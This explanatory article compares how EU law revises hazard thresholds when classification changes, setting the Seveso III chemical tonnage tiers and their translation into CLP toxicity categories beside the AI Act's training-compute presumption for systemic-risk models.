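# Revising hazard thresholds when classification changes: Seveso III and the EU AI Act

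## What do the two thresholds measure, and in what ways can they change?

The European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) sets rules for preventing major accidents with dangerous chemicals and limiting the harm they cause. It is known as Seveso III, after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976, and it replaced the 1996 directive, Seveso II, on 1 June 2015. The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates artificial intelligence, and one of its chapters covers the large models that developers build into chatbots and many other products. Both laws use a quantity to decide who bears their heaviest duties. Seveso III uses the tonnes of dangerous substances on a site, and the AI Act uses the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. Lawmakers chose these quantities as measurable proxies for danger, and they sometimes have to revise the thresholds.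 A revision can add or remove legal duties for a site or model that has not itself changed.

A warehouse that holds 30 tonnes of a liquid in Category 2 for acute toxicity, and no other dangerous substance, is outside Seveso III because the duties for that category begin at 50 tonnes. New test data might lead regulators to move the liquid to Category 1, where the lighter set of duties begins at 5 tonnes and the heavier set at 20. The warehouse would then go directly from outside the law to its stricter level, even though the quantity stored had not changed.

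Raising a threshold can also remove a presumption about a model. The Austrian regulator RTR estimates that training Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to the German trade article *Neu*. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25. If the European Commission, the EU's executive, raised it to 10^26 (a round figure, for illustration), the Act would stop presuming that this model belongs to the most capable class. Both cases are coverage changes, in which the rule changes but the thing it covers does not.

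### Tonnes and tiers

Seveso III applies to establishments, meaning whole locations under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present. Annex I of the Directive lists these substances in two parts. Part 1 has 21 hazard categories, such as flammable gases, and Part 2 has 48 entries for named substances or groups of substances, such as chlorine. Nearly every entry has two qualifying quantities. A site becomes a lower-tier establishment when it holds the smaller quantity and an upper-tier establishment when it holds the larger one. The quantities range from one kilogram, for certain dioxins and related compounds, to 50,000 tonnes, for the upper tier of ordinary flammable liquids.

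| Entry in Annex I | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Acute toxic, Category 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Acute toxic, Category 2 | 50 | 200 |
| Flammable gases, Category 1 or 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Chlorine (named) | 10 | 25 |
| Hydrogen (named) | 5 | 50 |
| Methanol (named) | 500 | 5,000 |

Where a substance appears in both parts, the threshold for the named substance applies. The lower-tier threshold for flammable gases is 10 tonnes, but hydrogen, which is a flammable gas, has its own entry with a lower-tier threshold of 5 tonnes. A named entry can also favour the operator. Methanol is toxic by inhalation as well as flammable, so without its own entry it would fall under the toxicity category, whose thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes are a tenth or less of methanol's current ones.

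To find a site's tier, an operator divides the largest quantity of a substance that is present, or likely to be present, at any one time by the qualifying quantity for each tier. A result of 1 or more puts the site in that tier. A waterworks with 12 tonnes of chlorine has a ratio of 1.2 for the lower tier, where the qualifying quantity is 10 tonnes, and 0.48 for the upper tier, where it is 25 tonnes, so the site is lower tier. If a site holds several substances and none reaches its own qualifying quantity, the operator adds up the ratios separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and any sum of 1 or more brings the site into the scheme. The scheme is therefore more sensitive than the table suggests, because a change in one substance's qualifying quantity can change a site's status even if the site holds only a modest amount of it.

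Operators in both tiers must notify the national authority of what they hold and write a major-accident prevention policy. Upper-tier operators must also produce a safety report showing that they have identified the possible accidents, taken the necessary measures and drawn up internal emergency plans. The Directive uses the term "other establishments" for sites whose status changes for some reason other than a change in their own stock. An operator who brings in more chlorine must notify the authority before doing so. An operator whose site falls under the Directive because the rules changed has a year to send the notification and the policy, and two years to send a safety report if the site is in the upper tier.

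This structure was not new in 2012. The consolidated annex of Seveso II (European Union, 2012) already had named substances, categories, two columns of tonnages and the same precedence for the named entries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive judged in its *Introduction to the Seveso III Directive* that the new Directive "does not fundamentally alter the regulatory regime". The Directive changed the terms used to classify chemicals.

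### Hazard classes, old and new

A hazard class is a type of harm that a substance can cause, such as explosion, fire, poisoning from a single dose, or the death of river life. Categories within a class rank severity, and Category 1 is the most severe. To classify a substance, a company or regulator compares test results with published criteria. The classification therefore depends on both the substance's properties and the cut-offs chosen for the criteria, and an authority can change the cut-offs without any change in the substance.

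For decades the EU classified chemicals by its own conventions. Directive 67/548/EEC covered single substances and Directive 1999/45/EC covered mixtures, with labels such as "very toxic" and "toxic", and Seveso II tied its tonnage thresholds to those labels. An amendment to Seveso II, reproduced by EU Monitor, also required the Commission to keep a current list of the substances that harmonised decisions under the 1967 directive had placed in Seveso's categories.

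Meanwhile, the United Nations drew up the Globally Harmonised System (GHS) so that countries would classify and label chemicals in the same way. The GHS is not binding law, but the EU put it into force through Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP), which replaced both older directives. Seveso II still relied on the old classes, which were about to disappear. In the recitals of Seveso III, which give the reasons for the law, the EU acknowledged that CLP's classes were "only partially corresponding" to the old ones. For example, the cut-off points for acute toxicity differed. The EU therefore could not update Annex I simply by replacing old names with new ones, and the recitals required any replacement to maintain or raise the level of protection.

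### Training compute and systemic risk

The AI Act's counterpart to a dangerous substance is the general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets these criteria still does not qualify if it can perform only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

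Providers of models "with systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to establish before a model exists, so the Act adds a presumption. Under the text in force since 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model whose cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise.

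For many large language models there is a simple way to estimate the figure. The guidelines give it as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the line. The guidelines accept an error of 30% either way, so a provider could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 for a model that is in truth above the threshold. Tonnes of chlorine are easier to weigh.

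*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's research service, gives several reasons for counting the operations used in training, known as compute. Compute correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders can in principle check it. It also tracks cost, which keeps the burden on the richest developers. They call it the best available proxy before deployment, though an imperfect one.

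A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has had powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026, including fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

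Under Seveso III, a waterworks with 12 tonnes of chlorine is a lower-tier establishment, however safely its operator stores the chlorine. The AI Act's threshold only creates a presumption, which a provider may try to rebut by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Moving the figure of 10^25 would therefore shift the burden of proof for models between the old and new figures, without settling their status for good.

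An operator can drop a Seveso tier by selling some of its chlorine, but the cumulative compute used to train a model can only increase. A model above the AI Act's threshold therefore leaves the heavier regime only if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments or somebody changes the rule.

### Amendment, redefinition and drift

Who can change a rule depends on the legal instrument. Most important EU laws pass through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Commission proposes a text and both the European Parliament and the Council (ministers from the member states) must adopt it. The result may be a regulation, such as CLP or the AI Act, which applies directly, or a directive, such as Seveso III, which each member state writes into its own law. Parliament and the Council can also authorise the Commission to amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law alone, through a delegated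 act, which takes effect unless either of them objects. A dynamic reference is a passage that refers to another law as amended from time to time, so changes to that other law automatically take effect in the law containing the reference.

The most visible way to revise a threshold is to amend the number. Under Seveso III, the Commission can use delegated acts to amend Annexes II to VI but not Annex I, which sets the tonnages, so changing a tonnage requires the full legislative procedure. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 figure by delegated act.

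Redefinition changes what counts toward a threshold while the number stays the same. This happened to the warehouse holding 30 tonnes. The Annex I thresholds were still 50 and 200 tonnes for Category 2 and 5 and 20 tonnes for Category 1, but the liquid had moved from one category to the other. Such changes can happen under Seveso III because its notes classify substances "in accordance with" CLP and, according to its recitals, later adaptations of CLP are expected to alter the classification of some of them. Because this reference to CLP is dynamic, a decision about chemical hazards in general can change how accident regulation applies to a site.

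The equivalent in the AI Act is the counting rule, which determines which computations belong in the total. For example, a provider might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a model's main training and a further 3 × 10^24 to have another model write training text, most of which it discards. If only the computation that directly adjusts the model's parameters counted, the model would be below the threshold. But the European Commission tells providers to include the computation used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The provider could leave out the computation used to generate the text if the text were publicly accessible.

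Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a large one, is treated more leniently: the compute used for the large model need not count toward the small model's total. The Commission adds that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. If it dropped the exclusion for distillation, many small models could immediately cross the 10^25 threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them.

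In the remaining case, the number and the counting rule stay the same, but their relation to danger changes without anyone deciding it. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, so a count that once identified the most advanced models comes to describe ordinary ones. Erben and colleagues add that compute in the initial training phase has also become less closely linked to capability, because newer systems gain much of their ability from longer reasoning during use, synthetic data and forms of self-play. The Commission also does not regard high-impact capabilities as a fixed level, since they are defined as those of the most advanced models at the time.

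Seveso III is much less exposed to this. Unlike a compute threshold, a tonnage threshold rarely becomes outdated while it is left unchanged, because the Directive defines a hazard as an intrinsic property of a substance or physical situation. A tonne of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 2012. Housing may be built closer to a site, which raises the risk, but the Directive treats risk separately, through safety reports and land-use planning. Knowledge of a chemical's effects does change, but it normally reaches the tonnage scheme through a new classification, as a redefinition.

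A single revision can combine these types of change. When CLP replaced the old classes, the EU's legislators had to redefine which substances counted under Annex I and, in the same text, set a threshold tonnage for each new category.

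## How did Seveso III translate its thresholds into the new chemical classes?

Officials could match nearly every old hazard class for fire, explosion and harm to aquatic life with a new one and keep its tonnages. Poisons were harder to match. Seveso II divided them into "very toxic", with duties beginning at 5 and 20 tonnes, and "toxic", with duties beginning at 50 and 200. CLP instead has numbered categories of acute toxicity (harm from a single dose or a few hours' exposure), with different boundaries between them. The legislators kept both pairs of tonnages in Seveso III, so they mainly had to decide which new categories each pair should apply to.

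### Why a one-to-one translation failed

Toxicologists rank poisons by the amount that kills half of a group of test animals. They measure this as a dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight for swallowing and skin contact, and as a concentration in air over four hours' exposure for inhalation. A lower figure means a stronger poison. Both the old system and CLP set a ceiling for each class and route of exposure, and a substance takes the most severe class it qualifies for by any route.

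The old ceilings below come from Gyenes (2011), *Application of GHS Substances Classification Criteria for the Identification of Seveso Establishments*, the report of the expert group that prepared the translation. The new ceilings come from CLP, as given in REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic*. The old system classed weaker poisons than these as "harmful", and Seveso II did not cover them.

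| Route | Very toxic, up to | Toxic, up to | Category 1, up to | Category 2, up to | Category 3, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth (mg/kg) | 25 | 200 | 5 | 50 | 300 |
| Skin (mg/kg) | 50 | 400 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Vapour (mg/l) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| Aerosol: dust or mist (mg/l) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gas | 0.5 mg/l | 2 mg/l | 100 ppm | 500 ppm | 2,500 ppm |

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2010), which accompanied the proposal for Seveso III, uses oral toxicity as its example. The old system divided very toxic from toxic substances at 25 mg/kg, while CLP sets its boundaries at 5 and 50 mg/kg. Poisons that kill at 10 mg/kg and 40 mg/kg used to be in different classes, with tonnage thresholds that differed tenfold, but both are now in Category 2. Any single threshold for Category 2 would therefore be wrong for at least one of them by the old standard.

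For inhaled vapours, Categories 1 and 2 match the old "very toxic" and "toxic" classes. For skin exposure, Category 1 matches "very toxic", but the old "toxic" class ends partway through Category 3. For aerosols, the upper limit of Category 1 is a fifth of the old limit for "very toxic".

Gases also changed units. The old limits were weights per litre, while CLP uses parts per million, which depend on the number of molecules. The conversion therefore varies with the weight of the molecule. At 25 °C it is roughly

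mg/l ≈ ppm × M / 24,450,

where M is the molecular weight. Boron trifluoride has a molecular weight of about 68, so CLP's Category 1 ceiling of 100 ppm works out at 0.28 mg/l for that gas, well under the old 0.5. For ammonia (17) it is 0.07 mg/l. The lighter the gas, the further the new ceiling falls below the old one.

### Three imaginary substances in both systems

For example, a pesticide powder that kills at 15 mg/kg when swallowed, and is much less dangerous by other routes, was classed as very toxic under Seveso II, with thresholds of 5 and 20 tonnes. CLP puts it in Category 2, for which the Seveso III thresholds are ten times higher, at 50 and 200 tonnes. A depot with 30 tonnes used to be an upper-tier site, but it now holds only 0.6 of the lower-tier quantity and is no longer covered by the directive. The Commission pointed out that any site with between 20 and 50 tonnes of such a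 substance could go straight from the upper tier to being out of scope.

Suppose a solid is lethal at 150 mg/kg when swallowed, but tests have shown it to be fairly harmless on the skin and in the lungs. The old system classified it as toxic, and a factory with 300 tonnes was upper tier. CLP puts it in Category 3 by the oral route only. In Annex I as adopted, the 50-tonne entry (H2) covers Category 2 by every route but Category 3 only by inhalation, so this solid no longer has a toxicity threshold.

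Under an exception in note 7 to the Annex, a substance in Category 3 by mouth still belongs in H2 if nobody can derive a classification for inhalation or for skin contact, for example because conclusive data are missing. A new study that supplies the missing data can therefore take a substance out of the law's scope. If the solid had never gone through those other tests, the factory would have stayed in the upper tier.

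The third substance is a solvent whose vapour kills at 5 mg/l. The old toxic class for vapours stopped at 2 mg/l, so the solvent was classified only as harmful, and an operator could store any amount without toxicity duties under Seveso II. Seveso III's H2 category includes CLP's Category 3 for vapours, which runs up to 10 mg/l, so a plant storing 80 tonnes became a lower-tier establishment when Seveso III replaced Seveso II.

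Hardly any substances moved up into the strictest class, which has a 5-tonne threshold. CLP's ceiling for Category 1 is equal to or lower than the old "very toxic" ceiling for every exposure route, except for gases with a molecular weight above about 122. The translation could therefore loosen the rules at that end of the scale, but almost never tighten them.

### The technical working group

Work on a better fit began in January 2006, before the EU had adopted CLP, when the committee of national Seveso authorities decided to set up a group of experts. This Technical Working Group on Seveso and GHS held its first official meeting in February 2008 and met six times. The Commission said its experts came from member states, industry and environmental organisations. The membership list that Gyenes printed has ministries, safety agencies, research institutes, consultants, BASF, Merck and several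 trade associations, but no environmental campaign group.

The group was to avoid reducing the protection that Seveso II gave and to avoid any "unnecessary and significant extension" of the law's reach. Because the old and new classes had different ceilings, meeting either objective fully meant compromising the other. The group also had to keep the CLP categories as intact as possible, which ruled out the obvious remedy of splitting Category 2 at 25 mg/kg.

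By the second meeting, the members broadly agreed that very toxic should become Category 1 and toxic should become Category 2. That change alone would have meant the law covered fewer substances, because much of the old toxic class now fell in Category 3. After that, they argued mostly about how much of Category 3 to add back.

One proposal was a screening tool for substances in Category 3. An assessor would check each substance's test result against what were in effect the old ceilings: 200 mg/kg by mouth, 400 mg/kg on the skin, 2 mg/l for gases and vapours, and 1 mg/l for aerosols. The assessor would then ask whether the substance's physical form could allow people to be exposed by that route after an accident. This proposal came closest to preserving the old scope, but it also meant applying part of the old system to each substance within the new one. The Commission later discarded it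 as too complicated for businesses and authorities.

Another option was a decision tree that ranked the routes of exposure. Assessors would use inhalation data where they had them, because inhaled poisons are involved in major accidents more often than the others. They would use skin data only if there were no inhalation data, and oral data only if both were missing. Note 7 of the adopted Directive works in much the same way, using the oral result when the inhalation and skin tests have not been done.

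After the sixth meeting, the group was leaning towards adding Category 3 for oral exposure, aerosols and gases, and leaving it out for skin exposure and vapours. This was a sensible fit with the old ceilings. It reproduced the toxic class exactly for vapours, kept all toxic aerosols in, and widened the oral class only slightly, raising its ceiling from 200 to 300 mg/kg. The group put question marks in several cells of its final table, pending an impact assessment.

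### From E* to E

In its impact assessment, the European Commission rejected the group's preference, which it called option C, partly because a law that treats toxic vapours, aerosols and gases in Category 3 differently is hard to apply. CLP gives all three the same hazard statement, H331, so a warehouse manager who reads that code on a drum cannot tell which one it refers to. The Commission also objected that option C left out skin contact and vapours, both of which could harm people in an accident.

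Option D would have included all of Category 3. Operators could have used the label to tell which substances were covered, because everything in Categories 1 to 3 carries the word "danger" and a skull and crossbones. Of the four options examined in detail, it was also the only one that would have widened the law's overall scope, though only very slightly.

The Commission chose E*, which added Category 3 for skin exposure and all three forms of inhalation, but not for swallowing. The memorandum to its December 2010 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2010)781* (2010), defends this choice as covering the most likely routes of exposure in a major accident while barely changing the law's scope. Swallowing is not one of those routes because people near a burst tank breathe the chemical or get it on their skin.

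Parliament and the Council then negotiated for about a year and a half, and other combinations came up. *Estimating possible impact of the Seveso III Directive for the UK* (Wilday, Fraser and colleagues, 2014) compared six of them for the British authorities, who wanted evidence for the talks. All six equate very toxic with Category 1 and put Category 2 in the 50-tonne entry, but they differ in which parts of Category 3 they add to that entry. The last column, derived from the ceilings given earlier, shows the exposure routes for which the entry would leave out substances that used to count as toxic.

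| Option | Mouth | Skin | Vapour | Aerosol | Gas | Routes with toxic substances left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | No | No | No | No | No | Mouth, skin, aerosol, gas |
| E* (proposed in 2010) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mouth |
| E (adopted in 2012) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mouth, skin |
| X | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Mouth, aerosol |
| Y | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Skin, aerosol |
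| Y* | No | No | No | No | Yes | Mouth, skin, aerosol |

Options X, Y and Y* have the same defect that the Commission had found in option C. They treat gases differently from vapours and aerosols, but safety data sheets do not always say which physical state a toxicity figure applies to, as Wilday and colleagues noted. Only E, E* and the simple option remain workable, and the simple option gives up the most of the three.

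The difference between E* and E was whether they covered skin exposure. The legislators dropped it, and the Directive's recitals do not explain why. The Commission had argued against dropping it, writing in 2010 that E would give less protection because skin contact could matter in an accident.

A possible reason is that E* looked like an expansion to a government trying to limit new burdens. Category 3 for skin exposure runs from 200 to 1,000 mg/kg, whereas the old toxic class stopped at 400. Including it would have kept substances between 200 and 400 from dropping out, but it would also have brought in everything from 400 to 1,000. The Commission estimated that 95% of the sites affected by this part of Category 3 would be there because of substances that had not been classed as toxic under the old rules.

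Britain was such a government. Wilday and colleagues estimated that E would bring fewer new British sites under the directive than E*, and they credited their analysis with informing the British position and reducing the impact on British industry. This is probably the closest thing to a stated reason for E, but it comes from one country's regulator and is little evidence of what motivated the other governments or the Parliament.

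### How far the level of protection was kept

The legislators had committed to maintaining or raising the existing level of protection. If that means no substance should get a looser threshold than before, none of the six options meets this commitment.

None of the options kept the old thresholds for all very toxic substances. The thresholds rose from 5 and 20 tonnes to 50 and 200 tonnes for poisons that kill at between 5 and 25 mg/kg by mouth, and for aerosols that kill at between 0.05 and 0.25 mg/l. The Commission estimated that the law would no longer cover 314 sites as a result, but it saw "no real alternatives" because it wanted to keep the categories intact and the scope close to the old one.

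The legislators could have assigned the thresholds differently. In its final table, the working group was still asking whether to put Category 2 for aerosols in the 5-tonne entry. This would have kept the very toxic dusts and mists there, but tightened the rules for some that had been classified only as toxic. The legislators could also have given Category 2 a tonnage between the two old ones. The Commission acknowledged that the thresholds could be adjusted, but assumed for its analysis that the existing figures would carry over. It counted instead on a power to bring dangerous substances back into Annex I, which the legislators did not give it.

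The losses at the toxic line are easier to defend, at least for oral toxicity. When the working group designed the screening tool, it reasoned that an accidental release would not normally cause people to swallow a significant amount. A solid that is toxic only when swallowed is therefore unlikely to cause a major accident. However, many substances have been tested only for oral toxicity, and a substance that is toxic by mouth may well be toxic by other routes too. The Commission raised this as a drawback of both E and E*, but Note 7 addresses most of the objection.

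The case is weaker for skin exposure. Some members of the working group argued that people generally absorb no more through the skin than by breathing the vapour, so the vapour category would cover most of what matters. That argument works for volatile liquids, but a heavy, oily liquid gives off little vapour and can stay on the skin long enough to pass through. The screening tool flagged such liquids as a concern. Under E, the law no longer covers a liquid of this kind that kills at 300 mg/kg through the skin, unless it is toxic enough by another route, and there is no equivalent of note 7 for it.

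The new thresholds for aerosols are the hardest to justify. Everyone involved agreed that inhalation is the most important exposure route in a major accident, yet the threshold for a dust that kills at 0.1 mg/l is now ten times what it was. Arguments about exposure routes can't explain this increase, which resulted from where CLP set the boundary between its toxicity categories.

Against these losses, the adopted text has one clear gain. It covers vapours between 2 and 10 mg/l, which Seveso II ignored. The Commission conceded that option E* "could lead to a small decrease in protection levels", and E covers less than E*. This weakens the otherwise reasonable argument that the law now puts more emphasis on inhalation and less on ingestion, with overall protection about the same.

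### Named substances as corrections

Because a named entry takes precedence over a chemical's class, it can correct an unwanted result for that chemical without affecting others. The 2010 proposal added only three gases and extended the existing entry for petroleum products to heavy fuel oil. The list that Parliament and the Council adopted had eleven more new entries.

The table compares some of the quantities in the adopted Annex with those that the substance's class would otherwise have given it.

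| Substance | By class (tonnes) | As named (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Boron trifluoride | 50 / 200 | 5 / 20 |
| Hydrogen sulphide | 10 / 50 | 5 / 20 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 10 / 50 | 50 / 200 |
| Methyl acrylate | 50 / 200 | 500 / 2,000 |
| Tert-butyl acrylate | 50 / 200 | 200 / 500 |
| Heavy fuel oil | 200 / 500 | 2,500 / 25,000 |
| Weak bleach (sodium hypochlorite mixtures) | 100 / 200 | 200 / 500 |

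The three gases have their own entries to keep their old thresholds, according to the memorandum that EU Monitor reproduces. All three are fairly light, so the change to parts per million weakened their classification. Without its entry, boron trifluoride would have moved from very toxic to Category 2, and its threshold would have been ten times higher. Hydrogen sulphide's toxicity classification would have changed in the same way, but it is also flammable. The lowest threshold applies when a substance has several hazards, so the thresholds for flammable gases would have applied. Ammonia's entry benefits operators, because ammonia also counts as a flammable gas under CLP and its threshold would otherwise have dropped from 50 tonnes to 10.

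The working group had considered the same treatment for several other gases, including sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide, but neither of those two is in the adopted list.

A named threshold can also be higher than the threshold for the substance's class. A plant with 300 tonnes of methyl acrylate, a liquid used in making plastics, would be upper tier by its class, but with a named threshold of 500 tonnes it has no duties for that substance. Wilday and colleagues used a survey of British sites to find the five substances most likely to bring new sites into the law: methyl acrylate, tert-butyl acrylate, the soil fumigant Dazomet, diisopropylamine and dipropylamine. Higher named thresholds would keep most of those sites out. Wilday and colleagues wrote that all five substances got such entries, but the adopted Annex includes only the first three.

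Methyl acrylate and several of the others are flammable as well as toxic, and Note 21 prevents their high toxicity thresholds from also relaxing the rules on fire. If an operator keeps one of these liquids above its boiling point, or processes it under conditions such as high pressure that could cause a major accident, the operator must use the lowest applicable threshold. For methyl acrylate above its boiling point, that is 10 tonnes instead of 500.

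Heavy fuel oil, a case unrelated to the toxicity categories, was expected to be newly classified as toxic to aquatic life. That would have given it thresholds of 200 and 500 tonnes and probably brought power stations and cement works that burn it under the directive. The Commission proposed to treat it like diesel and other petroleum products, whose thresholds are so high that it expected almost no new sites. It justified this by consistency with the other fuels, and gave no evidence that a spill of heavy fuel oil would harm a river less than a spill of other substances in the same class.

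The Commission was stricter on bleach than Parliament and the Council. Sodium hypochlorite had lost an old concentration-based exemption, and according to an industry survey, 200 or more sites, many of them warehouses, might come under the law. The Commission preferred to follow the classification. Parliament and the Council instead created an entry for mixtures with less than 5% active chlorine and no other relevant hazard, and doubled the lower-tier threshold for them.

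The working group worried that naming only a few substances would lead to unequal treatment, and thought general categories were a much better concept. Its concern was reasonable, since two liquids with identical test results can now have thresholds ten times apart because only one of them turned up in a survey. But with the categories and their tonnages fixed, naming substances was the only precise tool left. The legislators used it both to retain protection and to limit the cost of the new rules, though after the first three gases they used it mostly to limit cost.

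### Aerosols and the other hazards

The translation also produced a health entry, H3, for chemicals that can seriously damage an organ after a single exposure without killing. It has thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes and replaces an old warning phrase for very serious irreversible effects. Under the guidance values in REACH Online's *Classification criteria for substances*, a chemical can qualify if it does such damage at oral doses of up to 300 mg/kg. The law can therefore cover a substance that damages the nerves at 250 mg/kg when swallowed, but not the hypothetical solid that kills at 150 mg/kg.

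Flammable aerosols needed the most work of the physical hazards. These are spray cans, not the toxic dusts and mists above. Under Seveso II, operators added up the flammable contents. CLP classifies the can as a whole, so the working group had to find a tonnage of cans about as dangerous as the old tonnage of contents.

The group chose thresholds of 150 and 500 tonnes for aerosol cans containing flammable gas or a highly flammable liquid, and 5,000 and 50,000 tonnes for other aerosol cans. One analysis it used assumed that an average can is 30% liquefied petroleum gas. On that assumption, 150 tonnes of cans contain 45 tonnes of gas and 500 tonnes contain 150, compared with thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes for the gas alone, so the new thresholds are slightly stricter than before. An alternative based on the two CLP categories of aerosol failed because warehouses did not record which category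 their cans were in. Industry asked for 1,300 and 5,200 tonnes, which would have exempted about 200 warehouses, but the Commission refused.

For flammable liquids, the limits on flash point, the temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite, rose from 21 and 55 °C to 23 and 60 °C. CLP also lets companies leave some liquids with a flash point above 35 °C unclassified if they do not keep burning in a test. The working group noticed that the law might not cover such liquids even when they were hot or under pressure, so it added wording to include them.

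Organic peroxides had been spread over the old explosive and oxidising classes. Seveso III gave them their own entries at the same tonnages, together with self-reactive substances, which are chemically similar. The working group advised leaving out solids that catch fire on contact with air because Seveso II had not covered them, but the Commission included them with the equivalent liquids for consistency. The environmental classes for single substances matched the old ones almost exactly and kept their thresholds of 100 and 200 tonnes for the more severe class and 200 and 500 tonnes for the less severe one.

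## How many sites did the realignment bring in, release or move between tiers?

Before the new classes took effect, the Commission forecast how they would affect sites across the EU, and Britain did the same for its own sites. Both expected a few per cent of sites to come under the law, drop out of it or change tier. For the option that became law, the Commission predicted that the total number of sites covered would fall, while Britain first estimated that its total would rise. The site counts published since 2015 are too coarse to show which forecast was closer.

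### The forecast for the EU

Seveso II covered about 10,000 sites in 2010. The European Commission's *Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2010) estimated that the realignment could bring in up to 342 new sites (3.4%) under option D, which covered all of Category 3. Under option E, which the legislators later adopted, the realignment could reduce the total by up to 405 sites (4.2%), with 415 leaving and ten entering.

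The full assessment by the European Commission gives exits and entries separately for each option. Adding them together gives the churn.

| Option | Exits | Entries | Net change | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 324 | 131 | −193 | 455 |
| D | 314 | 342 | +28 | 656 |
| E (adopted in 2012) | 415 | 10 | −405 | 425 |
| E* (proposed in 2010) | 405 | 221 | −184 | 626 |

Option D would have changed the legal position of 656 sites, more than any other option, but increased the total by only 28 sites, or 0.3%. Option E had the largest net change and the least churn. Ranking the four options by the size of their net change gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by churn.

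The consultancy COWI supplied the data behind these estimates. It listed 108 substances near the class boundaries, 21 linked to the old "very toxic" class and 87 to "toxic", and worked out which would cross a boundary. Estimating how many sites this would affect was harder, because nobody had good records of which hazard had brought each site under the law. The Commission assumed, from a database of Seveso plants, that health hazards accounted for 30% of sites. It assigned 70% of those to very toxic substances and 30% to toxic ones.

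On these assumptions, about 880 sites, or 9% of the total, were covered because of toxic substances. Options D and E* would newly cover 21 substances because of skin contact. That is 24% of the 87 toxic substances, so the Commission added 24% of the 880 sites, or 211. This method counts each toxic substance as about ten sites, regardless of how many sites store it. The estimate that option E would bring in ten sites therefore comes from a single gas, and the estimate of 314 sites released under every option comes from six very toxic substances.

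The list also contained none of the weaker toxic vapours that Seveso III newly covers, because COWI had no data on them and identified no substances in that group. The figure of ten entries therefore leaves out the one clear extension of the law, which was also where option E was most likely to bring sites in. The Commission acknowledged that this gap made its estimate of new sites too low.

The Commission tried other assumptions, such as a 50% share for health hazards and twice as many substances, and concluded that only radical changes would make a significant difference. This seems to understate the effect of the share. The estimates are proportional to it, so a 50% share would make them all two-thirds larger and raise the estimated number of exits from 415 to about 690, or 7% of the sites then covered.

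Two other choices by the Commission affected the totals. COWI had allowed for named substances that would restore some of the lost coverage, and had estimated a net loss of 88 sites for option C and a net gain of 133 for option D. The Commission removed this allowance, reducing the net number of sites by 105 in each case. It also left mixtures out of the calculation. A British study had found that the new rules for classifying mixtures could move sites in either direction and would, if anything, reduce the law's scope, but the Commission did not rule out unexpected effects.

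Hazards other than toxicity added few sites. The new thresholds for spray cans might bring in 20 to 40 sites across the EU, although a French check suggested they would slightly reduce the number in France.

### What entries and exits cost

Every operator had to check its inventory against the new classes, whichever option the legislators chose. The European Commission estimated the cost at €7.6 million, or €1.7 million a year when spread over five years, about €200 a year per site. The options themselves ranged from a saving of €1.1 million a year under option E to a cost of €4.9 million under option D. These sums are small compared with the €52 million a year that industry already spent on administration under Seveso II.

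A revision with no net change in the number of sites could still cost industry several million euros a year, because a new site costs more than a departing site saves. Under option D, the 342 entries would have cost about €17,000 each per year, while the 314 exits would have saved about €8,000 each. A site that leaves has already paid for its notification and any safety report, so it saves only the cost of keeping them up to date, whereas a new site has to pay for both preparing and updating them.

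These estimates cover only paperwork. The Commission could not estimate the cost of physical changes such as monitoring equipment or containment walls, because it varies too much from site to site. Some companies would also pay to stay below the Seveso thresholds. A metal-finishing firm had spent €40,000 on reducing its vats to get below one, apparently because this was cheaper than complying. A firm that did this in response to the realignment would be counted as neither an entry nor an exit.

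### The British survey, step by step

A forecast based on individual substances is of little use for a depot that stores several. Suppose a depot holds 30 tonnes of a poison that has moved to a less severe class, together with 3,000 tonnes of petrol. The poison no longer reaches any threshold, but the petrol still reaches the lower-tier one, so the depot moves from the upper tier to the lower tier and the law still covers it. Wilday and colleagues tried to capture such cases by asking operators what their sites stored.

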